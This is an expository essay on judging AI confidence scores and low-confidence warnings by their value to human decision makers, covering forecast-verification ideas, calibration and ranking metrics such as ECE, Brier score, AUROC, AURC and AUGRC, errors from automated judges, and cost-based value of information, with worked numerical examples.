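# Judging AI confidence signals by how much they help people decide

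## Confidence scores and warnings, and what makes them useful

Many AI systems produce an output, such as a diagnosis, a translation or an answer to a question, along with a number that predicts whether that output is right. This number is a *signal*, and it is usually a confidence score, such as "90%". Some developers keep the signal inside the software. Others show it, as a figure or a warning, to the person who has to act on the output, hoping it will help them decide which outputs to accept and which to check or override. Researchers have found many ways to compute signals, and they mostly evaluate them by comparing the scores with a record of right and wrong outputs. Far fewer studies have tested whether people make better decisions when they see the score.

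In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether a person in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about the person, such as age, occupation and marital status. Some also saw a machine-learning model's prediction, with a message that the model was correct "N times out of 10" on similar individuals. Workers could follow the model or overrule it, and they earned 5 cents for a right answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. The model alone was right about 84% of the time, so the message was meant to help workers spot the other 16%. Outside the laboratory, people can usually also check the answer, though this takes time. A doctor can order another test, and a lawyer can open the cited judgment.

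Zhang and colleagues used a classifier, a model that sorts cases into fixed classes and computes a probability for each one. They took N from the probability of the most likely class. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write free text instead of choosing from a short list of classes, so developers often use other methods. They can ask the model the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree, ask it to state its confidence in words or as a percentage, or train a separate error detector on past outputs that someone has marked right or wrong. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested a simple detector of this kind, a "linear probe" that takes the model's internal activations as its input. All these methods give a result of the same form, which *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) defines as $q = \mathcal{Q}(y,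 x, \theta)$, a single number computed from the output $y$, the input $x$ and the model's parameters $\theta$.

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer now and a wrong one a minute later. Yang and colleagues therefore separate the chance that *this response* is correct from the share of responses the model would get right if it answered the same question repeatedly. If a model succeeds in 6 tries out of 10, the ideal score for the question is 0.6, while the ideal score for one response is 1 or 0, because that response is either right or wrong. Someone deciding what to do with an answer needs the score for that response.

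### From a score to a warning

A *warning* is a flag, highlight or notice of low confidence that a person sees when the signal crosses a *threshold*. With the threshold at 70%, the software marks the outputs whose confidence is below 70%, and the person no longer sees whether a score was 69% or 12%. Each output is either right or wrong and either has a warning or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes.

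| | Output is wrong | Output is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | error caught | false alarm |
| **No warning** | error missed | correct silence |

"Caught" means only that the warning appeared in the right place. The person still has to find the mistake and put it right.

Weather forecasters count the same four outcomes. *Forecast verification*, a web guide by meteorologists, works through an invented year of rain forecasts. The forecaster predicts rain on 120 days, and it rains on 82 of them. On the other 245 days the forecaster predicts none, and it rains on 23. Read "rain" as "AI error" and "forecast of rain" as "warning", and the same figures describe 365 AI outputs with 82 errors caught, 23 errors missed, 38 false alarms and 222 correct silences. They yield three shares:

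- The *base rate* is the share of all outputs that are wrong before anyone consults the signal: 105 of 365, or 29%.
- The *positive predictive value* is the chance that an output with a warning is wrong: 82 of 120, or 68%. Meteorologists call this the success ratio.
- The *negative predictive value* is the chance that an output without a warning is right: 222 of 245, or 91%.

The predictive values are the figures a user needs, because the user can see whether there is a warning and cannot see whether the output is wrong. One can also read the table the other way, starting from the errors. The warnings cover 82 of the 105 errors, a detection rate $H$ of 78%, and they fall on 38 of the 260 right outputs, a false-alarm rate $F$ of 15%. These two numbers describe the detector. To get from them to the predictive values one needs the base rate $b$ as well:

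$$\text{PPV} = \frac{bH}{bH + (1-b)F}, \qquad \text{NPV} = \frac{(1-b)(1-F)}{(1-b)(1-F) + b(1-H)}$$

If the AI improves until only 2% of its outputs are wrong, then 200 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and the same detector puts warnings on 156 of them. It also puts warnings on 1,432 of the 9,800 right ones. The positive predictive value has dropped from 68% to about 10%, so nine warnings in ten are now false alarms, even though the detector hasn't changed. The negative predictive value has risen to 99.5%, but 98% of the outputs were right to begin with. How well a warning performs in use depends on how often the AI is wrong there, so a test set that researchers built to contain many errors will make warnings look more reliable than they will be in use.

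Setting the threshold so that the software warns more often reduces missed errors but increases false alarms. *Forecast verification* uses fog at airports as an example where a forecaster may be right to predict a rare event more often than it occurs, because a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. This reasoning assumes that people keep heeding the warnings, but they may stop if most of them are false.

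In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) estimated how much a confidence threshold can reduce checking. Ahuja ran four language models on six kinds of document work from financial services, such as extracting terms from fund documents, and assumed that a firm would tolerate errors in 1% of the output. A reviewer would inspect the least confident items first and stop at the threshold. If the tool gave no confidence figure, the reviewer had no basis for stopping and had to inspect everything. If the tool had to cite its sources and state a confidence, the share to inspect fell to 49%. These tools were no more accurate than the plain ones (94.8% of items right, against 96.2%), so the reduction came from knowing which items to check.

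Ahuja set the threshold on half of the cases and applied it to the other half, as a firm would have to do in practice. The remaining errors stayed within the 1% limit in 17 of 20 configurations. With hindsight about where the errors were, a reviewer could have stopped at 40%. These results come from one independent researcher's calculation, and four of the six kinds of work used synthetic documents. More important here, no real reviewer was involved, and the calculation in effect assumes one who follows the ranking exactly and catches every error in the items inspected.

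### Quality and value

Meteorologists had to deal with the difference between an accurate forecast and a useful one long before AI developers did. Allan Murphy's essay *What is a good forecast?* (1993), still the usual reference, distinguishes three things people mean when they call a forecast good. *Consistency* is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster believes. *Quality* is the match between the forecast and what happens. *Value* is the benefit, economic or other, that decision makers get from using the forecast.

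Quality and value carry over to AI signals without much strain. A signal has quality if its scores match the actual pattern of right and wrong outputs. It has value if the person who sees it makes fewer costly mistakes, or spends less time on checking, than the same person would without it. (Consistency has a rough counterpart too: *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raises the possibility that the confidence a language model states does not fit the actions it takes.)

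Quality and value can each occur without the other. *Forecast verification* gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value because everybody already knew what to expect. Ahuja's results include a similar case for AI, in which every model extracted every fixed field correctly. A confidence score of 100% on each of those items would have been perfectly accurate, but a firm that already knew the tool's record on such work would have learned nothing from it.

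The guide's opposite example is a weather model that predicts scattered thunderstorms over a region. The storms arrive, but not in the spots the model predicted. This forecast would score poorly on most standard measures, yet it could be very useful to someone writing the public forecast for the region. Similarly, an error detector might highlight the wrong sentence in a paragraph that does contain a mistake. It scores badly when judged sentence by sentence, but it still directs the reader to the right paragraph.

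Murphy wrote that the relationship between quality and value is nonlinear, and that better quality may even bring less value unless one accounts for quality's many aspects. *Forecast verification* lists nine of them. Two have close counterparts in AI research. Reliability, which AI researchers call calibration, is whether stated confidence matches how often outputs are right, so that "90%" means right nine times in ten. Discrimination is whether right outputs get higher scores than wrong ones. A developer can improve one aspect, leave another unchanged or make it worse, and end up with a signal that helps people less.

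Murphy still favoured giving probabilities. In *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Brown quotes his view that forecasters who ignore uncertainty generally cause the largest possible loss of both quality and value. Palmer and Richardson (2014) open *Decisions, decisions…!* with another line of his, "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value". A forecast gets its value by influencing what users decide, so its value differs from user to user. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) therefore calculates value separately for users with different ratios of the cost of a precaution to the loss it prevents. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) points out that the way epidemic forecasts are presented also matters. *Wind Energy* (2013), on forecasts for power grids, acknowledges that nobody knows exactly how better calibration benefits decision makers, especially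 if they do not use the forecasts in the best way.

Research on AI signals has mostly measured quality. According to *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, a language model's confidence scores are usually tested on how well they predict which outputs are correct. Yang and colleagues describe such tests as measures of usefulness in later decisions, but in Murphy's terms they measure quality, because they don't count anyone's gains or losses. In *From Calibration to Collaboration*, Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 methods for language models and concluded that current practice is not the best way to produce scores that help people decide. One of their three complaints is that developers optimise metrics that don't necessarily indicate how useful the scores will be later.

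### Three kinds of user

If a confidence signal's value depends on how it is used, we have to specify who uses it. Theorists and experimenters have different users in mind, and the census task shows how much this matters. Suppose the message reads "correct 9 times out of 10", but the model is right in only 6 out of 10 cases that carry this message. Suppose also that a worker who ignored the model would be right in 7 out of 10 of those cases.

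An *ideal user* makes the best possible use of the signal. This user knows from a long record that answers scored "9 out of 10" are right only 6 times in 10, and so relies on their own judgment instead. At 5 cents for a right answer and minus 2 for a wrong one, that earns an average of 2.9 cents a case. The inflated score does this user no harm because they can translate any score into the frequency behind it. The most that anyone with the same knowledge and stakes could gain from the signal is therefore what the ideal user could gain.

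A *literal user* takes the stated confidence as the true probability and acts on it. Here the stated confidence is false, so this user follows the model expecting 4.3 cents a case but gets 2.2, which is 0.7 cents less than they would get by ignoring the message. In the actual experiment, the literal reading would have been safe, because the stated probabilities matched the outcomes very well when Zhang and colleagues checked their models.

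Real people differ from both of these, partly because they bring knowledge of their own. Zhang and colleagues built a second model without marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and told the workers who used it that they could see something the model could not. In two experiments, they found that confidence scores can help people trust the model in the right cases, but that this alone isn't enough to improve decisions. They suspected that the person must also have enough knowledge that the model lacks to make up for its errors.

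People also read confidence scores in habitual ways. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), 181 participants took a multiple-choice exam with a language model's answers and an uncertainty estimate beside each one. They relied on the model more when the score was relatively high and less when it was relatively low, which falls short of reading it as an exact probability, though the researchers call this result preliminary. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, study how people mentally recalibrate an AI's confidence, which is a step towards the ideal user. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found in a randomised experiment that people's confidence in themselves shifts towards the confidence the AI displays, so the signal may already have influenced the judgment a person compares it with.

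People also run out of time. *PA-User* (2026) accounts for this by simulating a reader of AI-written text who has a limited budget of effort. Each check uses some of that budget, and items that are harder to judge use more. At the end of a session, the budget recovers by a fixed amount, which may restore it partly or fully. The simulated reader also learns how far to trust each type of source, but learns less from items accepted unchecked, because only their obvious failures come to light. These are modelling assumptions, not measurements of real readers, but they show how a reader might check a doubtful item early in a session and leave the same item unchecked later, when too little effort remains.

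## What calibration error, discrimination scores and risk–coverage curves measure

Developers often don't know what kind of user will read a signal, so they test it without users. They compare its scores with which outputs were right or wrong and summarize the result as a single number. Several such metrics are in use, and they can rank the same two signals in opposite orders.

In an invented example, an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. Signal A gives every answer a confidence of 0.80. Signal B gives 700 answers a confidence of 0.99, and 35 of those are wrong. It gives the other 300 a confidence of 0.90, and 165 of those are wrong. Nobody could use signal A to decide which answers to check, because it is the same for all of them. Signal B is too high at both levels, but someone who checked only the answers at 0.90 would review 165 of the 200 errors.

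### Calibration error and the Brier score

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy. To compute it, one sorts the outputs into $M$ groups with similar confidence, takes the gap in each group, and weights it by the size of the group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of outputs, $n_m$ the number in group $m$, $\text{acc}_m$ the share of that group that is right, and $\text{conf}_m$ its average confidence. Signal A has a single group with confidence 0.80 and accuracy 0.80, so its ECE is 0, the best possible value. Signal B's answers at 0.99 are right 95% of the time, and its answers at 0.90 only 45% of the time. Its ECE is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.163, so its stated confidence is off by about 16 percentage points on average.

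By this measure A is perfect and B is poor, because ECE doesn't measure whether the scores differ from one output to the next. A developer who knows an AI's overall accuracy can print that figure beside every output and get an ECE close to 0 on further outputs of the same kind. A low ECE therefore doesn't show that a signal carries any information about individual outputs.

The ECE also depends on the width of the groups. Suppose a third signal gives 0.85 to the 700 mostly right answers and 0.80 to the 300 doubtful ones. If each value has its own group, the ECE is 0.175. With ten equal-width groups from 0 to 1, both values fall into the same group, and the calculation averages all the answers together before comparing confidence with accuracy. The ECE is then only 0.035, because the signal's underconfidence on the mostly right answers cancels most of its overconfidence on the doubtful ones.

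The *Brier score* needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. One can split this number into parts. Take all outputs with the same confidence $c_k$, and let $a_k$ be the share of them that are right. Their average squared error is $(c_k - a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k)$. If $w_k$ is the share of all outputs at that confidence and $\bar a$ is the AI's overall accuracy, then averaging over the confidence levels and rearranging gives

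$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a (1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The calibration term is similar to ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. *Resolution* measures how far accuracy at each confidence level is from overall accuracy, so it is 0 for any signal that never varies. The uncertainty term depends only on how often the AI is right.

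Signal A's Brier score is 0 − 0 + 0.160 = 0.160, and signal B's is 0.062 − 0.0525 + 0.160 = 0.169. B does slightly worse than A, which is constant, because B's calibration term is a little larger than its resolution term. But a developer with a record of past answers can replace B's 0.99 with 0.95 and its 0.90 with 0.45. This removes the calibration term and lowers B's Brier score to about 0.108, well below A's, as long as new answers resemble the old ones. Relabelling can't improve A, because A is already calibrated and gives every answer the same value. It is therefore useful to see the calibration and resolution terms as well as the total score.

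The total also depends on how often the AI is wrong. A constant signal on an AI that is right 98% of the time scores about 0.02, far better than the relabelled B, because there are few errors to predict. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to the Brier score because it mixes ranking with calibration. They study image classifiers that may decline to answer, and they want to measure how well the scores rank the outputs. The form of the Brier score they discuss also applies only to scores that come straight from the classifier's own probabilities.

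### Error-detection AUROC

The most popular measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) for error detection. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A signal that ranks every right output above every wrong one gets 1, and random confidence scores get 0.5 on average.

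In the example there are 800 × 200 = 160,000 such pairs. With signal A every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.50. With signal B the right answer has the higher confidence in 109,725 pairs and the lower confidence in 4,725, and the remaining 45,550 are ties, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. B is clearly better than A on AUROC, although it was worse on ECE.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer replaced B's two values with 0.95 and 0.45, or with 0.02 and 0.01, its AUROC would still be 0.83. A user who took "90%" literally on an answer with a 45% chance of being right would be badly misled, and AUROC does not detect this error.

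The AUROC also leaves out the base rate, which here is how often the AI is wrong. When the AI is rarely wrong, most warnings from an unchanged detector are false alarms, as the rain-forecast figures showed, but the AUROC stays the same. Traub and colleagues count this as a fault because, in their setting, a developer can prevent undetected errors either by detecting them or by building a classifier that makes fewer errors.

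### Selective risk and the area under its curve

In selective prediction the AI answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold $\tau$, and a person deals with the rest. *Coverage* is the share of cases the AI answers. *Selective risk* is the error rate among those cases:

$$\text{Selective risk}(\tau) = \frac{\text{wrong outputs with confidence} \ge \tau}{\text{all outputs with confidence} \ge \tau}$$

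If the AI in the example answers only when signal B is 0.99, it has 70% coverage at 5% risk. With signal A, it can only answer everything, at 20% risk, or answer nothing. If its developer picked 700 answers at random, the risk among them would still be about 20%.

A figure of this kind suits someone who has already set a requirement, such as "at most 5% errors". Traub and colleagues give the example of a patient whose scan the classifier has accepted. For that patient, the selective risk is the chance that the result is wrong. The figure leaves out what happens to the other 30% of cases, including whether the person who receives them gets them right and how long that takes.

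Researchers who compare methods usually don't want to commit to one threshold, so they plot selective risk at every coverage from 0 to 100% and take the area under this risk–coverage curve (AURC). The AURC is the average selective risk over all coverage levels, so lower is better. For signal A, the curve is flat at 20% and the AURC is 0.200. For signal B, with ties in random order, the risk stays at 5% up to 70% coverage and then climbs to 20%, giving an AURC of 0.075. A perfect ranking would have an AURC of 0.021 rather than 0, because at full coverage the AI must answer the 200 questions it gets wrong. *Excess AURC* is the AURC minus this best possible value, which is 0.179 for A and 0.054 for B.

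Traub and colleagues found AURC in dozens of papers and argue that it gives far too much weight to confident errors. The arithmetic behind their argument is short. Line up the $N$ outputs from most to least confident and let the AI accept them one by one. Once it has accepted $t$ outputs, each error among them adds $1/t$ to the selective risk. An error at rank $r$ therefore adds, on average over all coverage levels,

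$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=r}^{N}\frac{1}{t}$$

With 1,000 outputs, an error in first place adds 0.0075, one in tenth place adds 0.0047, and one in 500th place adds 0.0007. An error at the top of the list therefore counts almost eleven times as much as one in the middle.

The extra weight on confident errors comes from the small denominators at the start of the risk–coverage curve, not from the harm those errors do. If the only accepted output is wrong, the risk is 100%, but nobody would use a system at a setting where it answers one case in a thousand. One could still defend the extra weight, since people are least likely to check confident errors.

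Because of this effect, two signals with the same accuracy and AUROC can have different AURCs. Suppose two of ten answers are wrong. One signal ranks the wrong answers first and tenth, and another ranks them fifth and sixth. Both have the same AUROC, because each puts 8 of the 16 pairs in the wrong order, but the first has an AURC of 0.303 and the second 0.149. Traub and colleagues built a stronger example with 20 predictions, in which one signal had lower accuracy and lower AUROC than another but a better AURC.

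Geifman and colleagues introduced excess AURC to measure the quality of a signal independently of the AI's accuracy, but later researchers showed that it still depends on accuracy. A constant signal has an excess AURC of $-\text{acc}\ln(\text{acc})$, where acc is the AI's accuracy. That is 0.179 for an AI that is right 80% of the time and 0.049 for one that is right 95% of the time, though the signal is equally worthless in both cases.

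### Generalized risk and AUGRC

Traub and colleagues trace these faults to the denominator of selective risk, which counts only the cases the AI has accepted. They argue that a whole system should be judged by the probability that a case, before anyone knows whether the AI will accept it, ends in an undetected error. They call this the *generalized risk* and calculate it by dividing the number of wrong outputs that were accepted by the total number of outputs. For signal B at 70% coverage, it is 35 in 1,000, or 3.5%. The area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage is the AUGRC, the average rate of undetected errors over all coverage levels.

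An error at rank $r$ now adds $1/N$ at every step after the AI accepts it, so its weight falls linearly from the top of the list to the bottom. Moving an error from 500th place to first only doubles its weight. The two rankings of ten answers have the same AUGRC.

The AUGRC also has a simple formula, derived by drawing two outputs at random. The first output's confidence sets the threshold. Because that output can come from anywhere in the ranking, this amounts to picking a coverage level at random. The AUGRC is then the probability that the second output is wrong and has a confidence at least as high as the first.

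- Both outputs are wrong, with probability $(1-\text{acc})^2$. The second has the higher confidence half of the time, which contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$.
- The first is right and the second is wrong, with probability $\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})$. The wrong one has the higher confidence with probability $1-\text{AUROC}$, by the definition of AUROC.

Adding the two gives

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

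For signal A this is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.100, and for signal B it is 0.172 × 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.0475. The last term, 0.02, would be the value for a perfect ranking. The table lists the values for both signals and for the relabelled version of B.

| Metric | Signal A | Signal B | B relabelled 0.95 / 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.163 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.169 | 0.108 |
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
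| Selective risk at 70% coverage | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| AURC | 0.200 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Excess AURC | 0.179 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| AUGRC | 0.100 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |

The lower five rows depend only on the order of the confidence scores, so they do not change when B's developer relabels B's scores. None of the rows includes how much harm an error does or how much effort a check takes, so they cannot show whether a particular user should prefer B to A.

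The formula guarantees that AUGRC improves whenever accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same. Other summary metrics fail this seemingly minimal requirement. Traub and colleagues show that, even with a perfect ranking, F1-AUC gets worse as the AI's accuracy rises above about 56%.

AUGRC rewards both accuracy and ranking, so it does not measure the signal separately from the AI. An AI that is right 90% of the time and has a constant, useless signal gets an AUGRC of 0.050. That is almost the same as the 0.0475 for B, which has a far better signal on a weaker AI. A hospital that wanted the fewest undetected errors might reasonably treat the two as equals, but a doctor deciding which results to recheck would not, because only B's signal helps with that. Judging the signal alone requires using AUROC, or subtracting the best possible AUGRC and comparing methods on the same AI.

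The area under a risk–coverage curve averages over every coverage level, including those no one would use. Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over only the relevant range of coverage when the application is known.

### Does the choice of metric matter on real data?

Traub and colleagues applied 13 ways of computing a confidence score to image classifiers on six datasets, including wildlife photographs, tissue slides and pictures of house numbers. They ranked the 13 methods by AURC and again by AUGRC. The top three methods differed between the two rankings on five of the six datasets. They also redrew each test set 500 times at random and found the rankings stable under each metric, so the differences come from the metrics rather than from the random choice of test images.

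In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a handful of doubtful labels decided which of two confidence scores did better on AURC. One score came from DeepGamblers, a method that trains the classifier to hold back part of its bet. The other was based on how much the classifier's predictions vary when parts of the network are switched off at random. The DeepGamblers classifier was more accurate, and its score ranked right and wrong outputs better, but it did worse on AURC. Most of the penalty came from four very confident errors out of 446. An inspection of both methods' most confident errors found pictures that were hard to classify or mislabelled in the dataset. In the full ranking on CIFAR-10, the DeepGamblers score is eighth of 13 by AURC and third by AUGRC.

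No method consistently beat the simplest score across the benchmark. That score is the probability of the most likely class, the same kind of number that Zhang and colleagues turned into "N times out of 10" for their census workers.

The benchmark shows that a developer who picks a method by rank may choose differently under AUGRC than under AURC. No users took part, so it can't show which choice would serve them better. Traub and colleagues advise against choosing a method for an application from its rank alone, because some methods with neighbouring ranks swapped order when compared directly.

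### What language-model researchers report

Research on uncertainty in language models relies heavily on ranking metrics. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) examined 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation, published between 2020 and March 2026 in the main archive of computational linguistics. About 60% reported AUROC. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) lists methods with the kinds of metric their inventors used to evaluate them. Of the 41 listed methods that read a model's hidden states, 33 were evaluated with a ranking metric, 6 with a calibration metric and 2 with a scoring rule, the family that includes the Brier score.

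Much of the literature therefore shows that a score ranks wrong answers below right ones, but not whether answers scored 90% are right 90% of the time. That is enough if the software uses the score only to sort cases for review, but not if it shows people the number.

In *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) give an example where it makes sense to measure ranking. They had 14 language models grade students' answers to 14 questions, five times each, and computed uncertainty from how far the repeated grades disagreed. A teacher could then look at the least certain grades first. Their four main metrics all concern ranking or rejection. One of them, the C-index, measures whether larger errors tend to come with greater uncertainty, whereas AUROC treats every wrong grade alike, whether it is one point off or three. Simple measures of disagreement between the grades did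 better on average than methods that compared the models' written reasoning. Which method worked best depended most on the question being graded.

The same study also reports AUARC, the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of cases rejected. AUARC equals one minus AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve. Traub and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that accuracy–rejection curves share AURC's faults, so the measure used in the newer study still overweights confident errors.

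Papers that do report calibration sometimes compute it on numbers that were never probabilities. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2027), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, develop a score based on entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers spread when it answers the same question repeatedly. It is 0 when all the answers agree and can rise well above 1. They argue, rightly, that AUROC alone says nothing about whether the size of a score is meaningful, and so they add ECE. But ECE needs a confidence between 0 and 1. To get one, they rescale each uncertainty value $u$ by the smallest and largest values in the data:

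$$c = 1 - \frac{u - u_{\min}}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}$$

Rescaling gives the most uncertain answer in the test set a confidence of 0 and the least uncertain a confidence of 1, whatever the chance that either is right. The ECE can therefore depend heavily on a single answer. Suppose the 700 better answers in the example have an entropy of 0.2 and the 300 worse ones an entropy of 1.0. Rescaling turns these into confidences of 1 and 0, and the ECE is 0.17. If we add one more answer with an entropy of 2.2, the confidence of the 300 worse answers rises from 0 to 0.6. The ECE drops by about half, to 0.08, even though the original 1,000 answers and their entropies haven't changed.

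Extreme values may explain why perplexity had a high ECE in the paper. With one of the models, its ECE was between 0.47 and 0.56 on all four question sets, while most of the other scores stayed below 0.3. Perplexity has no upper limit, and a few extreme values would be enough to push nearly all the other answers to a confidence close to 1.

Dong and colleagues defend the rescaling on the grounds that it keeps the answers in order, that the formula for ECE requires only a number between 0 and 1, and that other researchers do the same. They also tried the theoretical limits of each score in place of the observed ones, and their own method was most often the best calibrated with both sets of limits. This supports their claim about which method is best calibrated, but it doesn't make the rescaled score a probability. A developer who wants to show people a percentage has to fit the relation between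 score and accuracy on a separate set of marked answers. Ilia and Aziz do this with a logistic regression to put seven signals on a common scale.

### When the marks are wrong

Every metric here requires knowing which outputs are correct. For image classifiers and multiple-choice questions, this mostly means looking up the label. Free text requires judgment, since "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer. Liang and colleagues note that papers use different tests of correctness, such as an exact match or an equivalent meaning, often without saying which, and that researchers then compare the results as if they measured the same thing.

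Researchers usually use software, not people, to judge whether answers are correct. In the survey by Ilia and Aziz, 61 of the 67 papers did so. The most common choice was another language model, in 26 papers, followed by measures of word overlap with a reference answer, in 19. Only 14 of the 61 checked the software against human judgment. Dong and colleagues, for instance, used GPT-3.5 as the judge. The grading benchmark is an exception. Its marks came either from existing datasets or from two expert graders, with a third grader where those two disagreed.

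Wrong marks distort the metrics even when they fall at random. Suppose a judge gets 10% of the marks wrong in the example, regardless of confidence. Signal B's AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.72 while signal A's stays at 0.50, which is chance level, so B's lead shrinks by a third. The judge also marks only 74% of the answers as right, so A's ECE rises from 0 to 0.06 even though A's stated confidence exactly matches the true accuracy.

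Ilia and Aziz had people mark four language models' answers to trivia questions, ranked seven signals by AUROC using those marks, and then repeated the ranking with marks from a range of automated judges. The best signals tended to lose the most AUROC. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the TriviaQA question set, the leading signal was the confidence the model stated when asked. Its AUROC was 0.92 with human marks and, on average, 0.11 lower even with the judges that agreed well with people. With the weakest judges, the ranking could reverse. For one Qwen model, the signal ranked first with human marks had an average rank of 6.3 with these judges, and the signal ranked last had an average rank of 1.3.

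In 4 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, however, the weakest judges made the best signal look better than it was. This can happen because real judges don't err at random. Earlier work that Ilia and Aziz cite found that answer length influences both the judges and many of the signals. If a judge tends to reject long answers and a signal tends to give them low confidence, the two agree for a reason unrelated to correctness, and the signal's AUROC goes up.

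For the same reason, a judge's overall agreement with people is a poor guide to how well it will rank signals. Judges with almost the same agreement produced quite different rankings, even when that agreement was very high. Ilia and Aziz recommend checking whether a judge puts the signals in the same order as human marks do, and repeating the check for each new task and set of signals. They found that 100 marked answers for each combination of model and question set were enough to tell good judges from bad ones, though the questions had short answers.

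## Decision theory: what a signal is worth and what miscalibration costs

Deciding whether signal B is worth more than signal A requires the cost of an error and the cost of a check, and none of these metrics includes either. Suppose a check costs 1, in dollars or in minutes, and always finds any error, while an error costs 4 if the user accepts the answer unchecked. An answer with a chance $p$ of being wrong then costs $4p$ on average if the user accepts it and 1 if the user checks it, so checking costs less on average when $p$ is above 25%.

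Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, trace this reasoning to a 1957 paper by Chow on character recognition. Chow's machine could reject a character instead of classifying it, and each rejection had a cost. If all errors cost the same, the rule is

$$\text{reject (or check) if}\quad P(\text{wrong}) > \frac{\text{cost of a rejection}}{\text{cost of an accepted error}}$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so someone who loses 400 from an error and 100 from a check should use the same 25% threshold.

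### The value of information

The *value of information* is the amount by which a signal lowers the expected cost of someone who makes the best possible use of it. If $a$ is the action, here accepting or checking, and $s$ is the score, then

$$\text{VOI} = \min_a \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(a)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_s\Bigl[\min_a \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(a)\mid s]\Bigr]$$

In the first term, the user has to treat all answers alike, while in the second they can choose a different action for each score. The value can't be negative, because an ideal user can always ignore the score. According to *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024), economists have valued predictions by the payoff of the resulting decisions since Blackwell's 1951 work.

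Without a signal, each of the 1,000 answers has a 20% chance of being wrong. That is below 25%, so the best policy is to accept them all, and the 200 errors cost 800. Signal A gives every answer the same score, so the cost stays at 800 and A is worth nothing. An ideal user of signal B knows that 55% of the 300 answers scored 0.90 are wrong, so they check all 300 and accept the other 700, which contain 35 errors. The checks cost 300 and the errors cost 140, for a total of 440, so B is worth 360. A perfect signal would lead the user to check only the 200 wrong answers, at a cost of 200, and would be worth 600.

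The same total follows from the coverage and selective risk of the last section. At 70% coverage and 5% risk, accepted errors cost 0.7 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.14 per answer and checks cost 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, for a total of 0.44. An ideal user therefore needs only the risk–coverage curve and the costs of errors and checks, which determine which point on the curve to choose.

B's value depends on these costs. The table gives the total cost of 1,000 answers for several costs of an accepted error, with the cost of a check fixed at 1. The last column is for a literal user, who believes that answers at 0.99 are wrong 1% of the time and answers at 0.90 are wrong 10%.

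| Cost of an accepted error | Check above this chance of error | No signal, or signal A | Ideal user of B | Literal user of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 4 | 25% | 800 | 440 | 800 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 1,000 | 580 | 1,600 |
| 25 | 4% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,175 |

B is worth nothing to an ideal user if an error costs less than about 1.8 checks, because even the doubtful answers aren't worth checking. It is also worth nothing if an error costs more than 20 checks, because then even the better answers need a check. It is worth most, 525, when an error costs exactly 5 checks, because a user without a signal would then do equally well by accepting every answer or checking every answer.

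These figures also assume that a check always finds the error. If checks find only half of errors, checking an answer saves $2p$ instead of $4p$, and the threshold rises to 50%. The 300 doubtful answers are still barely worth checking, but B's value falls from 360 to 30, so the quality of the check can matter more than the quality of the signal.

### When miscalibration costs something

With an error cost of 4, a user who takes B's scores literally gains nothing from them. They read 0.90 as a 10% chance of error, which is below their 25% threshold for checking, so they check nothing, at a total cost of 800. With an error cost of 8, B makes this user worse off. Without a signal they would have checked everything, at a total cost of 1,000, but because of B's high scores they accept everything, and the total rises to 1,600.

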